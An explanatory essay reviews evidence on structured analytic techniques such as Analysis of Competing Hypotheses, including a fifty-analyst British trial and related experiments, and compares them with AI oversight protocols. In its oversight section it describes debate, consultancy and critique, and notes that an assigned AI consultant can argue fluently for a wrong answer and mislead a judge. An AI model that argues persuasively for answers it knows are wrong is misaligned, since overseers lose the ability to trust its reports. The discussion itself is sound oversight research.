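# Evidence on structured analytic techniques and its bearing on AI oversight protocols

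## What analytic techniques and AI oversight protocols are meant to do

Intelligence analysts use secret reports, intercepted messages, satellite images and public sources to make judgements for governments, such as whether a neighbour will invade or whether a factory makes fertiliser or nerve gas. Their evidence is usually incomplete, and some of it may come from an adversary trying to mislead them. To guard against misjudgement, agencies in the United States, Britain and other Western countries train analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures for setting out assumptions, evidence and alternatives so that other people can check them. AI safety researchers have proposed comparable procedures, called oversight protocols, for people who have to judge the work of AI systems whose knowledge may exceed their own. In one of these protocols, two AI models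 debate each other before a human judge.

### The main techniques

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a review for the research organisation RAND, divides the techniques into three families, following a government guide. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments explicit, contrarian techniques challenge the current view, and imaginative techniques produce new perspectives and scenarios.

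The best-known diagnostic technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst rates each item of evidence against each hypothesis in a matrix and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Another diagnostic technique is the key assumptions check. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper in which analysts used one to challenge a widely shared judgement. The analysts identified four assumptions behind the judgement and weighed the evidence for and against each, then asked what would follow if an assumption were false and whether it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they recorded their confidence in each assumption and who dissented.

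Contrarian techniques need someone to take an opposing side. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a group's view, whether or not they disagree with it. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups build rival cases. A red cell is a standing unit with orders to challenge an agency's accepted analysis or to reason as an adversary would. Other techniques are more basic. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a handbook for Pentagon analysts, begins with advice on wording the question and gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a question that presupposes its answer.

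### Confirmation bias and the argument for procedure

One of the main purposes of these methods is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weigh or read evidence in favour of what one already believes. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, illustrated it with the agency's failure to foresee the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. CIA analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilising. But they believed that Egypt would not start a war it was bound to lose, and that it would lose until it had rebuilt its air force. Egypt's own deception campaign encouraged this belief. Ten years later their supervisor recalled that the team had decided not to panic until it saw "X". The team then kept raising its standard of proof. When X happened, it waited for Y, and after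 Y for Z, and by the time Z came the war was under way.

This is one man's recollection long after the event, and Davis concedes that anecdotes are no substitute for controlled experiments. From it, he argued that warning analysts about such biases does not protect them, just as knowing how an optical illusion works does not stop a person from seeing it. If self-knowledge fails, analysts have to set out their reasoning on paper, where contradictory assumptions and overweighted reports become visible. Expertise does not help much either. In what Davis calls the paradox of expertise, the people who know the most about a country have the most to unlearn when it does something unprecedented.

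Davis also conceded that an expert's settled view of a country gives satisfactory judgements most of the time, because events usually go on as before. A procedure that loosens such views could therefore help before a surprise but do harm in ordinary weeks, and a test made up only of surprises would miss that harm.

### From optional tricks to official doctrine

Davis had been working on the problem for decades. From 1983 to 1992 he ran a CIA seminar in which analysts presented case studies of intelligence successes and failures. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 1992) calls the framework into which an analyst condenses everything he or she knows about a subject a "mind-set". Richards Heuer, a CIA colleague, brought in findings from cognitive psychology. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects that work and sets out ACH. Davis wrote the book's introduction, but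 when he received a lifetime award in 2014, he said that it had taken him some 20 years to fully appreciate the benefits of structure. For most of this period, use of the techniques was optional for analysts.

That changed because of two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the October 2002 national estimate, which wrongly stated that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By Davis's account, one CIA weapons analyst later acknowledged that he or she had taken for granted the senior analysts' view that Iraq had such weapons, and had sifted the reports expecting to be able to make the case for a particular weapon.

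The U.S. *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* required the new Director of National Intelligence to put someone in charge of ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, "as appropriate". It also required regular reviews of finished reports for proper "tradecraft", or working methods. Although writers on intelligence often state that the Act made structured techniques compulsory, neither provision mentions matrices or assumption checks, and the agencies could still choose their methods.

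The agencies adopted structured techniques. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its 2008 handbook as a companion to the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. The primer, which the government issued in unclassified form in March 2009, opens with the "mind-set" problem. By 2014, as Artner and colleagues report, the Defense Intelligence Agency was training every new analyst in four key techniques, and Marine Corps intelligence had developed 28 structured models and methods with RAND's help. The 2008 handbook recommends its techniques as the "best first line of defense" against common biases. It also promises analysts that the more techniques they use, the more confidence they will have in their assessments, though added confidence is a benefit only if the assessments are also more often right.

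In December 2022, Congress passed a law that requires yearly training in the Director's analytic standards and lapses after five years, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. In December 2025, Congress added an annual survey of analytic objectivity and ended the yearly briefings its committees had received on the reviews of finished reports.

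### How far analysts use the techniques, and what agencies know about their effect

Some analysts never use the techniques, despite their official adoption. For his doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency, and one in three reported never using them. Analysts trained in the techniques were more likely to use them (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.41), as were those who thought them valuable, though this association was weaker (0.23). Time pressure was not significantly related to use. This seems at odds with RAND's interviews, in which almost everyone said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, but a survey of 80 people could easily miss a modest effect. In a later, smaller survey at a US fusion centre, an office where agencies pool their information, Coulthart and two colleagues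 found that most analysts considered the techniques useful, "just not for them".

In a RAND study, Artner and colleagues read 63 finished intelligence papers and counted 18 that showed the use of a structured analytic technique. The sample included 29 long CIA assessments and 14 National Intelligence Council papers, all from July 2014, and 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. The true number that used a technique may be somewhat higher than 18, since a brainstorming session or an assumptions check can leave no trace in the final text.

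None of the agencies whose staff RAND interviewed in 2014 routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of their work, and their general reviews of finished papers did not try to assess accuracy. Artner and colleagues judged the few existing experiments to be dated, mixed in their results and unlike real working conditions. They found little or no evidence on which technique counters which bias or suits which kind of problem, even though the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) had called knowing which technique to use for which problem essential to sound analysis. Coulthart's dissertation is more favourable. It reviewed a sample from a pool of more than 2,000 studies and reports moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy.

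### Overseeing AI systems

Scalable oversight is the general name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Researchers call it "scalable" because they hope supervision will keep working as the systems become more capable than their supervisors.

Suppose a payroll manager who cannot read code asks an AI system for a program that calculates the hours in each shift. The manager tries it on ten timesheets and gets ten correct answers. Unknown to the manager, the program subtracts the starting hour from the finishing hour, so it calculates a night shift from 22:00 to 06:00 as minus 16 hours instead of 8. The manager must decide whether the program is correct. The person who gives this verdict is called the judge, though in some experiments the judge is a weaker AI model.

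In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before the judge. One argues that the program is correct and the other that it is faulty. The second model can point to the night shift. The manager could never have found the fault in the code but can check the arithmetic in a few seconds. Debate relies on an opponent reducing a question that is too hard for the judge to one the judge can settle.

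In consultancy, a single AI model argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent, and the judge may question it. If the experimenter assigns the model to defend the program, it can explain the code fluently and dwell on the ten correct timesheets, and the night shift may never come up. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison for debate.

In critique, an AI model called the critic looks for faults in another model's answer and reports them to the judge. The critic might report both the night-shift fault and an imagined problem with leap years, and the manager would then have to work out which fault was real.

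A debate resembles the analysts' Team A/Team B exercises, and a critic acts partly as a devil's advocate. Intelligence analysis and AI oversight are worth comparing more closely because in both, a fallible person must reach a verdict from evidence and argument that others supply, and some of those others may be mistaken or may intend to mislead, as Egypt did in 1973. But an analyst is usually an expert on the subject and builds the argument personally, whereas the payroll manager is less skilled with code than any of the models.

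### Three yardsticks

Tests of these procedures measure different things under the common name of "better judgement". Three measures recur, and they can come apart.

Accuracy is agreement with a known answer. It is the most important measure and the hardest to obtain in intelligence work, where the correct answer may not be known for years, if ever. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing cases or using questions whose answers they already know. Artner and colleagues add that a carelessly designed accuracy score rewards easy judgments and penalises analysts who commit to a judgment on thin or contradictory evidence.

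A set of probability judgements is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. If exactly one of three groups planted a bomb, an analyst's probabilities for the three must sum to 100 per cent. Anyone can check this without knowing which group did it, which makes coherence attractive when the truth cannot be established.

The third yardstick, quality of process, concerns how an analyst reached a judgement. It covers the range of alternatives considered and whether a reader can follow the reasoning. Most of the standards the Director of National Intelligence set in 2007 concern process, for example that a paper should separate evidence from assumption and include alternative analysis where appropriate.

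Coherence, accuracy and process can each improve without the others. Suppose an analyst gives the three groups probabilities of 60, 40 and 30 per cent, which add up to 130. Cutting the first figure to 30 makes the judgement coherent, but also less accurate if the first group planted the bomb. If the analyst then adds a page that lists every assumption and discusses each rival explanation, but leaves the numbers alone, this improves the process behind the judgement without changing its accuracy. If the first group did plant the bomb, a colleague who names it on a hunch, without giving reasons, does best on accuracy and worst on process.

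The split also appears in real cases. In RAND's sample, the papers that used techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes than the rest and were clearly better at alternative analysis. However, the technique they used most often was the alternative scenario, and any paper built from alternative scenarios will contain alternatives. RAND did not examine accuracy, but Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published in 2005, in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and a co-author replied that agencies write scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict. This is a fair defence of scenarios on the third yardstick, but it means giving up the claim that they meet the first.

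### The choice of comparison group

A result on any of these measures also depends on what the experimenter compares the technique with. In RAND's sample, analysts chose whether to use a technique, and every paper that used one dealt mainly with open questions about the future, where alternatives come naturally. Some of the other papers dealt with factual questions about the present. The difference in range may therefore reflect the subject as much as the technique. Artner and colleagues call for controlled experiments in which one group of analysts uses a technique and another does not.

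Random assignment prevents self-selection, but the experimenter must still decide what the control group does. If its members get less time or coaching, the treatment group's gain may come entirely from the extra time or coaching. If they learned the same technique the year before, the experiment may show no difference even though the technique works. If the control group is free to use its own methods, the experiment addresses the choice an agency actually faces, which is whether to replace its analysts' current methods.

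With AI systems there are more possible baselines, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. If managers who watch debates judge 75 programs out of 100 correctly, and managers with no help judge 60 correctly, debate has helped them. Consultancy is a weaker baseline than it may seem, because experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a manager who believed every word would score 50. Debate may therefore beat consultancy more because a lone persuasive adviser can mislead managers than because debate helps them. And if the AI system is right about 90 of the programs when simply asked whether each one works, the managers would have done better to accept its answers.

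## A trial of the competing-hypotheses matrix with fifty British analysts

In 2018 researchers published a controlled experiment of the kind RAND's reviewers had called for. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to tackle a problem either with ACH, the matrix technique, or however they liked. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities the analysts gave. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written working. Both papers describe the same 50 people doing the same task, so they count as one piece of evidence.

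### The eight steps of ACH

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer argues that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the available reports support it, and stop looking if they do. But most of those reports may fit other answers just as well. ACH replaces this habit with eight steps.

The analyst first lists the possible hypotheses (step 1), preferably with colleagues who see the matter differently, and then lists the evidence and arguments for and against each (step 2). The second list should include assumptions, as well as events that should have happened if a hypothesis were true but did not. Heuer warns against rejecting a hypothesis merely because no evidence supports it, since an adversary who hides its preparations well leaves little evidence.

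In step 3 the analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and fills it in row by row, judging how consistent each item is with every hypothesis before moving to the next. The aim is to find diagnostic evidence, which is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. A high temperature, for example, shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer illustrates the step with invented evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He rates Saddam Hussein's public statement on the matter as consistent with every hypothesis, because Saddam might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something.

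In step 4 the analyst rewords or merges hypotheses where necessary and deletes the rows that do not discriminate between them. The analyst waits until step 5 to work down the columns and rank the hypotheses by the evidence against each. In step 6 he or she checks whether the ranking would survive if a few crucial items were wrong or planted. The analyst then reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, not just the favourite (step 7), and names future events that would change the ranking (step 8).

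Each cell of the matrix holds one of five ratings, from highly inconsistent (−2) through neutral (0) to highly consistent (2). To rank the hypotheses, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings in each column, which gives each hypothesis an inconsistency score. The hypothesis with the score closest to zero counts as the most likely.

Heuer was less mechanical about this than later users. He called the count of minuses only a "rough ranking" and told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." A team at the research laboratory PARC, working with Heuer, set fixed scoring rules when it turned the method into a computer program. The program, described in the draft technical paper *ACH0* (Good, Shrager and colleagues, 2004), counts one point against a hypothesis for an inconsistent item and two for a very inconsistent one. It doubles these points for evidence of high weight, halves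 them for evidence of low weight, and leaves out all other entries. Good, Shrager and colleagues acknowledged that the method cannot supply accurate probabilities.

### How the scoring rule departs from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It starts from the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before anyone has looked at the evidence. The prior is then multiplied by the likelihood of each item, which is the probability of seeing that item if the hypothesis were true. For independent items E1 to En,

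P(H | E1, …, En) ∝ P(H) × P(E1 | H) × … × P(En | H),

and a final rescaling makes the results for all the hypotheses sum to 1.

Mandel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example in which five items of evidence bear on two hypotheses. Hypothesis A has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. Four of the five items fit A very well, while only one fits B, and only weakly. But ACH counts only the negative ratings, so A scores −2, B scores −1, and the analyst should favour B.

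ACH does not tie its ratings to probabilities, so comparing it with Bayes' theorem requires some invented ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the five ratings from highly consistent to highly inconsistent stand for likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The likelihoods for A multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0656, and those for B to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0263. If the two hypotheses were equally probable at first, A now has a probability of 0.0656 / (0.0656 + 0.0263), or about 0.71. B is less probable even though there is less evidence against it, because four of the five items were more likely under A. Three of those four had a likelihood of 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B, so each shifts the odds towards A by a factor of 1.8. The other is consistent with B but still fits A better. The fifth item shifts the odds back towards B by a factor of 3, which is not enough to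 offset the other four.

ACH would give the right answer if the fifth item had a likelihood under A of less than about 0.04. Seeing the item would then nearly rule out A, and B would lead under Bayes' theorem too. Heuer had this kind of case in mind when he wrote that a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis, while no amount of consistent evidence can prove one. Mandel and colleagues suspect that he misapplied the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists can refute a universal law but never prove it. One black swan, for example, refutes the claim that all swans are white. But whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon is a question about one country at one time, and few reports could settle it outright.

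Multiplying scores instead of adding them does not solve the problem if supporting evidence is still left out. The PARC program had a second scoring method that multiplied a hypothesis's score by 0.85 for each inconsistent item and by 0.85 squared for each very inconsistent one. In the example, this gives A a score of 0.46 and B a score of 0.54. Good and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a true Bayesian model because it left out supporting evidence.

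ACH also has no place for priors. If one hypothesis was nine times as probable as another before the evidence came in, nothing in the matrix records it. Nor does the method define "consistent", which could mean that the evidence is likely given the hypothesis, that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, or just that the two seem to go together. Analysts who agree about the evidence can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that three analysts all see five weak items against A and three stronger items against B. All of them give A a score of −5. An analyst who is quick to use the −2 rating scores B at −6 and favours A, one who uses it for only two of the items scores B at −5 and has a tie, and one who never uses it scores B at −3 and favours B. (The example comes from Mandel and colleagues, who print the conclusions of the quickest and the slowest analyst the wrong way round.)

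The case for such a crude rule is practical. Good and colleagues argued that sound methods of combining probabilities need many conditional probabilities, which analysts seldom have, and that people stop using impractical methods. Heuer's chapter does allow an analyst to enter in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood Bayes' theorem requires. But the chapter gives no rule for multiplying these figures or including a prior.

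### The trial's design

The analysts in the trial averaged just under 28 years of age and 14 months of experience, though a few had served much longer. All had enrolled in training at a British intelligence organisation, where the trainers asked them to take part. Half had a half-day ACH session with class exercises before the experiment, and then received an answer sheet that took them through the eight steps. The other half had their ACH session after the experiment. The researchers could not recruit more analysts because the organisation changed its training.

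The problem concerned a man captured in a fictional region called Zuma, where four tribes live. The Acanda make up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20 per cent, the Conda 30 per cent and the Dengo 45 per cent. The Acanda and the Conda are hostile, and the Bango and the Dengo are friendly. Analysts read how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, and which ones the man had. For instance, he spoke a language called Zimban, which 75 per cent of the Acanda and the Conda speak but only 25 per cent of the Bango and the Dengo. He had taken a truth serum, so analysts did not have to consider whether he was lying. Each analyst worked alone on paper. At the end, all of them gave a probability for each tribe and for the man being friendly or hostile, and rated how useful each of the 12 characteristics had been.

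The task supplied all the necessary numbers, so the researchers could calculate a best answer with Bayes' theorem. It gives the Conda a probability of 46 per cent, the Dengo 31, the Bango 15 and the Acanda 8. The calculation assumes that the cues are independent. The analysts were not told this, but Dhami and colleagues found no sign in the written answers that anyone had thought otherwise. "Accuracy" in this trial therefore means agreement with the calculation, and even the best answer, the Conda, would be wrong about such a man more often than right.

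The likelihoods that Mandel and colleagues publish can be used to work out what answer different methods would give. An analyst who weighed all 12 cues perfectly but forgot the base rates, treating the four tribes as equally large, would have put the Acanda first, at 36 per cent, and the Conda second, at 33. The Acanda are in fact the smallest tribe and the least likely answer. If an analyst using ACH marks a likelihood of 0.10 as highly inconsistent and one of 0.25 as inconsistent, every tribe gets an inconsistency score of −7. Counting likelihoods of 0.40 as inconsistent too moves the Dengo to −9 and leaves the other three tied. Likelihoods could be translated into ratings in other ways, but these results suggest that an analyst who followed ACH faithfully had little chance of finding the answer. Dhami and colleagues themselves note that ACH will diverge from Bayes' theorem when base rates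 are as unequal as these.

### Accuracy and coherence

The main results were as follows.

| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Sum of the four tribe probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
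| Correlation of usefulness ratings with the cues' real value | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Mean absolute error is the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the calculated ones, so the ACH users were off by 26 percentage points per tribe and the controls by 21. If ACH made no difference at all, a gap this large between the groups would still arise by chance about one time in seven (p = .14). The two groups named the right tribe about equally often. One control analyst gave no conclusion, and only 16 controls wrote down a conclusion about all four tribes, which is why the totals differ. (The 2019 paper gives the controls' 2 correct rankings out of 16 as 4.9 per cent, a misprint for 12.5.)

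Neither group's probabilities were coherent. The four tribe figures should have summed to 100 per cent, but averaged 177 per cent among ACH users and 154 per cent among controls. The difference between the groups was again not statistically significant (p = .13). When the same analysts judged only whether the man was hostile or friendly, their two figures summed to 95 per cent in the ACH group and 98 per cent in the control group. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people give the parts of a thing more total probability than they give the whole. The total for the four tribes exceeded the total for the two camps by 82 points with ACH and 56 without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .08).

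Most of the ACH users' error came from these inflated totals. Once Mandel and colleagues rescaled each analyst's answers to sum to 1, the difference in accuracy between the groups shrank to 0.01. The average rank correlation between an analyst's ordering of the tribes and the correct one was also similar, at 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without. There is therefore no sign that ACH changed how well analysts could tell a likely tribe from an unlikely one.

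Both groups were poor at that. An analyst who gave every tribe 25 per cent would have had an error of about 0.14, well below either group's. One who ignored all 12 cues and simply gave the population shares would have had an error of about 0.10 and a rank correlation of 0.8, but would have named the Dengo as most likely. Of the 49 analysts who named a tribe, 17 were right, compared with about 12 expected from blind guessing. The psychologist Jon Baron also rescaled the answers and compared each analyst's four figures with the same figures shuffled among the tribes. The real answers had an average error of 0.13 and the shuffled ones 0.16, so the analysts' figures were in a sensible range but carried very little information about which tribe was which. Mandel and colleagues concede that this made any difference between the groups harder to detect, and suggest that the general weakness may matter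 more than the comparison.

The groups differed much more clearly in their use of base rates. Just 3 of the 25 ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, against 13 of the 25 controls (p = .002). Some of this difference may reflect what people wrote down, since the ACH answer sheet had no line for base rates and the controls had blank paper. But one would also expect it from a procedure that directs attention to the evidence alone. Oddly, the controls still did not name the right tribe more often than the ACH users. Perhaps some of them relied too heavily on base rates and chose the Dengo, the largest tribe.

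### Better ratings of the evidence

ACH users did far better than the control group on one measure, judging which cues were useful. Mandel and colleagues calculated each cue's probability gain, which is how much knowing the cue improves one's chance of naming the right tribe, and compared it with the analysts' own ratings of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group (p < .001). The researchers had predicted this benefit, reasoning that an analyst who has to rate each item against every hypothesis will notice which items discriminate. ACH users had also just sorted the cues by usefulness in step 4, so they had practice before they gave their ratings. Still, Heuer designed the technique partly to help analysts find diagnostic evidence, and it did so in this trial.

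The gain did not make the answers more accurate. In the control group, analysts who rated the cues well tended to have smaller errors (r = −.42), but this relation was almost absent among ACH users (r = −.10). Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH focuses analysts on the rows of the matrix, one item at a time, and then has them combine the evidence in each column with a crude sum. If so, analysts learn which cues matter but have no good way to use that knowledge.

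This is plausible, but the data for it are thin. The researchers had not expected the pattern and say that others should try to replicate it. With groups of 25, a gap as large as the one between −.42 and −.10 can arise by chance (p is about .25). The ACH users had also all become fairly good at rating cues, so differences in that skill could explain little of the variation in their accuracy.

### Whether the analysts followed the steps

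Few of the ACH users followed the technique as taught, which matters for all of these results. All 25 drew the matrix and rated the evidence in it, but only 5 chose a hypothesis using the inconsistent evidence alone, as instructed. Another 19 counted evidence both for and against, and one counted only supporting evidence. Ten skipped the sensitivity check in step 6, and 7 listed no future indicators. Only one analyst applied the ratings consistently from cue to cue. Nine ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix, while none of the 16 controls for whom Dhami and colleagues could make the comparison had such a mismatch.

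Heuer said that the analyst should decide, not the matrix, which would excuse a few of those nine, but he also told analysts who disagreed with their matrix to go back and add whatever was missing. The 19 who counted evidence both for and against a hypothesis departed from the method and came closer to Bayes' theorem. Dhami and colleagues consider this an improvement because it wastes less information. Agencies also count both kinds of evidence. The British defence intelligence handbook of 2013 tells analysts to score how likely each item would be if the hypothesis were true and add up the scores, including those for supporting evidence, and still calls this ACH. Dhami and colleagues also cite an earlier report of army intelligence officers who resisted the technique after training and repeated instructions.

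Many of the controls did something close to ACH. Fourteen of the 25 drew a matrix without being asked, with the tribes across the top and the cues down the side. They could have done this without knowing the technique, since a table is the obvious way to handle 12 percentages for each of four tribes. Of the 20 controls who made a matrix or a list, 16 counted evidence both for and against, and the other 4 counted only support. This was in line with their instructions, which were to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic items and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Step 7 of the ACH group's instructions had the same wording.

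The control analysts' instructions included a fair part of the method, and more than half of them reinvented its central tool, so they were not simply "left to their own devices", as Mandel and colleagues describe them. The trial therefore compared a half-day course and an eight-step sheet with a short prompt to consider every alternative. An agency deciding whether the course is worth the time can count the trained analysts' lapses as part of the result, because its own staff would lapse too. However, the trial is a weak test of the inconsistency score, because only five people used the rule as written, too few to support any conclusion. The case against the score rests on the comparison with Bayes' theorem.

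The controls also showed little bias for ACH to remove. All 25 identified the four hypotheses, though the question had supplied them. No one had long-held opinions about the Conda or a published estimate to defend, unlike an analyst who has believed for years that Egypt will not attack.

### No benefit found, but harm not established

Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH failed to improve the analysts' judgement, and they argue that it can impede judgement. They calculate a 62 per cent chance that an ACH user drawn at random would be less accurate than an analyst drawn at random from the other group, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. They had often met a "nothing to lose" attitude among people who teach such techniques, and they urge agencies to give it up.

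The evidence that ACH failed to improve accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. A trial with 25 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered large, but only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting one of half a standard deviation. The observed gap in accuracy was 0.43 of a standard deviation in the controls' favour. In the units of the accuracy measure, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. That interval is compatible with both real harm and no effect. A later paper, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), describes the ACH group as only marginally less accurate.

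The same interval is also evidence against a sizeable benefit, because even at its favourable end ACH reduces error by only a tenth of the controls' error. The counts of correct choices are far less informative. The right tribe was named by 9 of 25 analysts using ACH and 8 of 24 controls, which is consistent with ACH making analysts anywhere from about 24 percentage points less likely to 29 points more likely to choose correctly.

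Some of the harm to process was statistically significant. ACH users neglected base rates, rated the evidence less consistently, and ended with tied hypotheses much more often (20 of 25, against 3 of 16 controls). More ties are to be expected when a few small whole numbers replace percentages. But ACH users took account of all 12 cues more often than the controls did (23 of 25, against 17 of 25). An agency that cared about process would have to weigh the harms against this benefit, though none of these effects produced a detectable difference in accuracy.

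In both papers, the researchers anticipate the objection that real intelligence problems are messier than the tribes of Zuma. They see no reason why a technique that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a murky one, where reports are vague and sources may lie. This reply is reasonable for combining evidence, but not conclusive, because ACH had analysts in the trial replace an exact likelihood of 10 per cent with a rating, and at work they would have no exact figure to lose. The reply is weaker for the parts of ACH that the tidy problem did not test. The sheet listed every hypothesis, so step 1 could not help anyone, and the truth serum removed the deception that Heuer wanted analysts to look for in step 6. To test those steps, researchers would have to leave the correct hypothesis off the sheet, or plant a false report, and see which group noticed.

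## Other tests of the competing-hypotheses matrix and the defence of it

The trial with British analysts could not show whether ACH weakens a belief someone already holds, or whether it helps with the vague and partly unreliable reports analysts usually receive. Other experiments come closer to those conditions.

### Attachment to an early favourite

The first experiment on ACH and confirmation bias used a real, unsolved case, the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. The US Navy considered three causes: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had produced a static spark, or the gun captain had hidden an incendiary device among the bags. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) reported the experiment in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, written for the research organisation MITRE. They sent 60 items of evidence on the case to 24 employees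 of a large research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts.

The evidence came in four rounds of 15 items, and after each round the participants divided 100 points among the three causes. Half of them took an ACH tutorial and rated each item against each cause as they read it. The other half read the same items without a matrix and filled one in only at the end. Nobody has conclusively established the cause, so the researchers could not score accuracy. They looked at whether people who favoured a cause after one round rated the next round's evidence as more supportive of it. A correlation of zero would mean earlier beliefs had no influence on how people read new evidence.

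| Correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.28 (12 people) | 0.36 (12 people) |
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

Both groups showed the bias, and the overall difference between them was not significant. People almost never mistook evidence against a cause for evidence for it, or the reverse (14 of 984 ratings), but they gave more weight to evidence for their favoured cause than to comparable evidence for a rival. ACH seemed to reduce this tendency sharply among the novices but not at all among the experienced analysts.

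The result for novices would matter if it were solid, because agencies teach ACH to new recruits. Cheikes and colleagues report a p-value below .001, but their test counted each person nine times, once for each cause in each of three rounds, so 12 novices counted as 108 observations. If each person counted once, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in three. The true p-value lies between these two figures, depending on how closely each person's nine scores are correlated. The novices without ACH also rated the evidence after reaching their final view, while the ACH users rated it as it arrived. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that this delay mattered, but they could check only among the experienced participants.

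ACH did not clearly help people to change their minds either. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favoured the ramming and the gun captain, while the full set, by their own ratings, favoured friction. Over the four rounds, ACH users raised friction from 23 points to 32 and the others lowered it from 30 to 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups still put ramming first. ACH had a clearer effect on how people misread items that the researchers considered neutral. People without ACH read meaning into such items 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they took the item as support for a cause. ACH users made more of these misreadings, 101, but they were split almost evenly between support and contradiction.

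Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario in an experiment published in 2019 and also found no reduction in confirmation bias. ACH did not reduce serial position effects, in which evidence gains or loses weight because of its place in the order. Whitesmith points out that many well-known experiments on these biases had fewer than 50 participants, and that a small sample does not by itself mean too little statistical power. This is true when the effect is large, but it does not make the MITRE comparison of 7 novices with 5 reliable. Karvetski and Mandel treat all of that experiment's results as uncertain, whether or not they favour ACH.

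Two larger experiments are from legal research. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and a list of 24 questions, of which they could ask six. Some of the students had learned about ACH, and the rest had read general information about biases. Both groups chose more questions that might point to innocence than to guilt, and considered the exonerating evidence more important. The two groups' ratings of the suspect's guilt did not differ before or after the questions. But the students showed no confirmation bias for ACH to remove, and only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

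In the most recent controlled test, published in April 2026, participants showed a bias for the matrix to remove, called adversarial allegiance, in which expert witnesses may lean towards the side that hired them. German courts call on psychologists to assess whether a witness's statement is credible. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 people with some knowledge of these assessments read a summary of a child sexual abuse case. They told each participant that the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution (lawyers for the alleged victim) had retained them. Half then used an ACH matrix. The other half followed the usual German method, which also requires experts to test alternative hypotheses but leaves them freer in how they do it.

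The retaining party made no difference to the credibility ratings, but it did affect which evidence people stressed. Those working for the defence emphasised material that undermined the statement more than those working for the accessory prosecution did. ACH had no significant effect on either measure. Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier attempts to counter the same allegiance, none of which worked. One team either told people to consider information for and against the statement or gave them three alternative scenarios after they had read the file. Another team presented an alternative scenario beforehand. A person whose leaning comes from a role may well be able to complete the whole matrix and still keep that leaning.

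### Uncertain reports in place of exact figures

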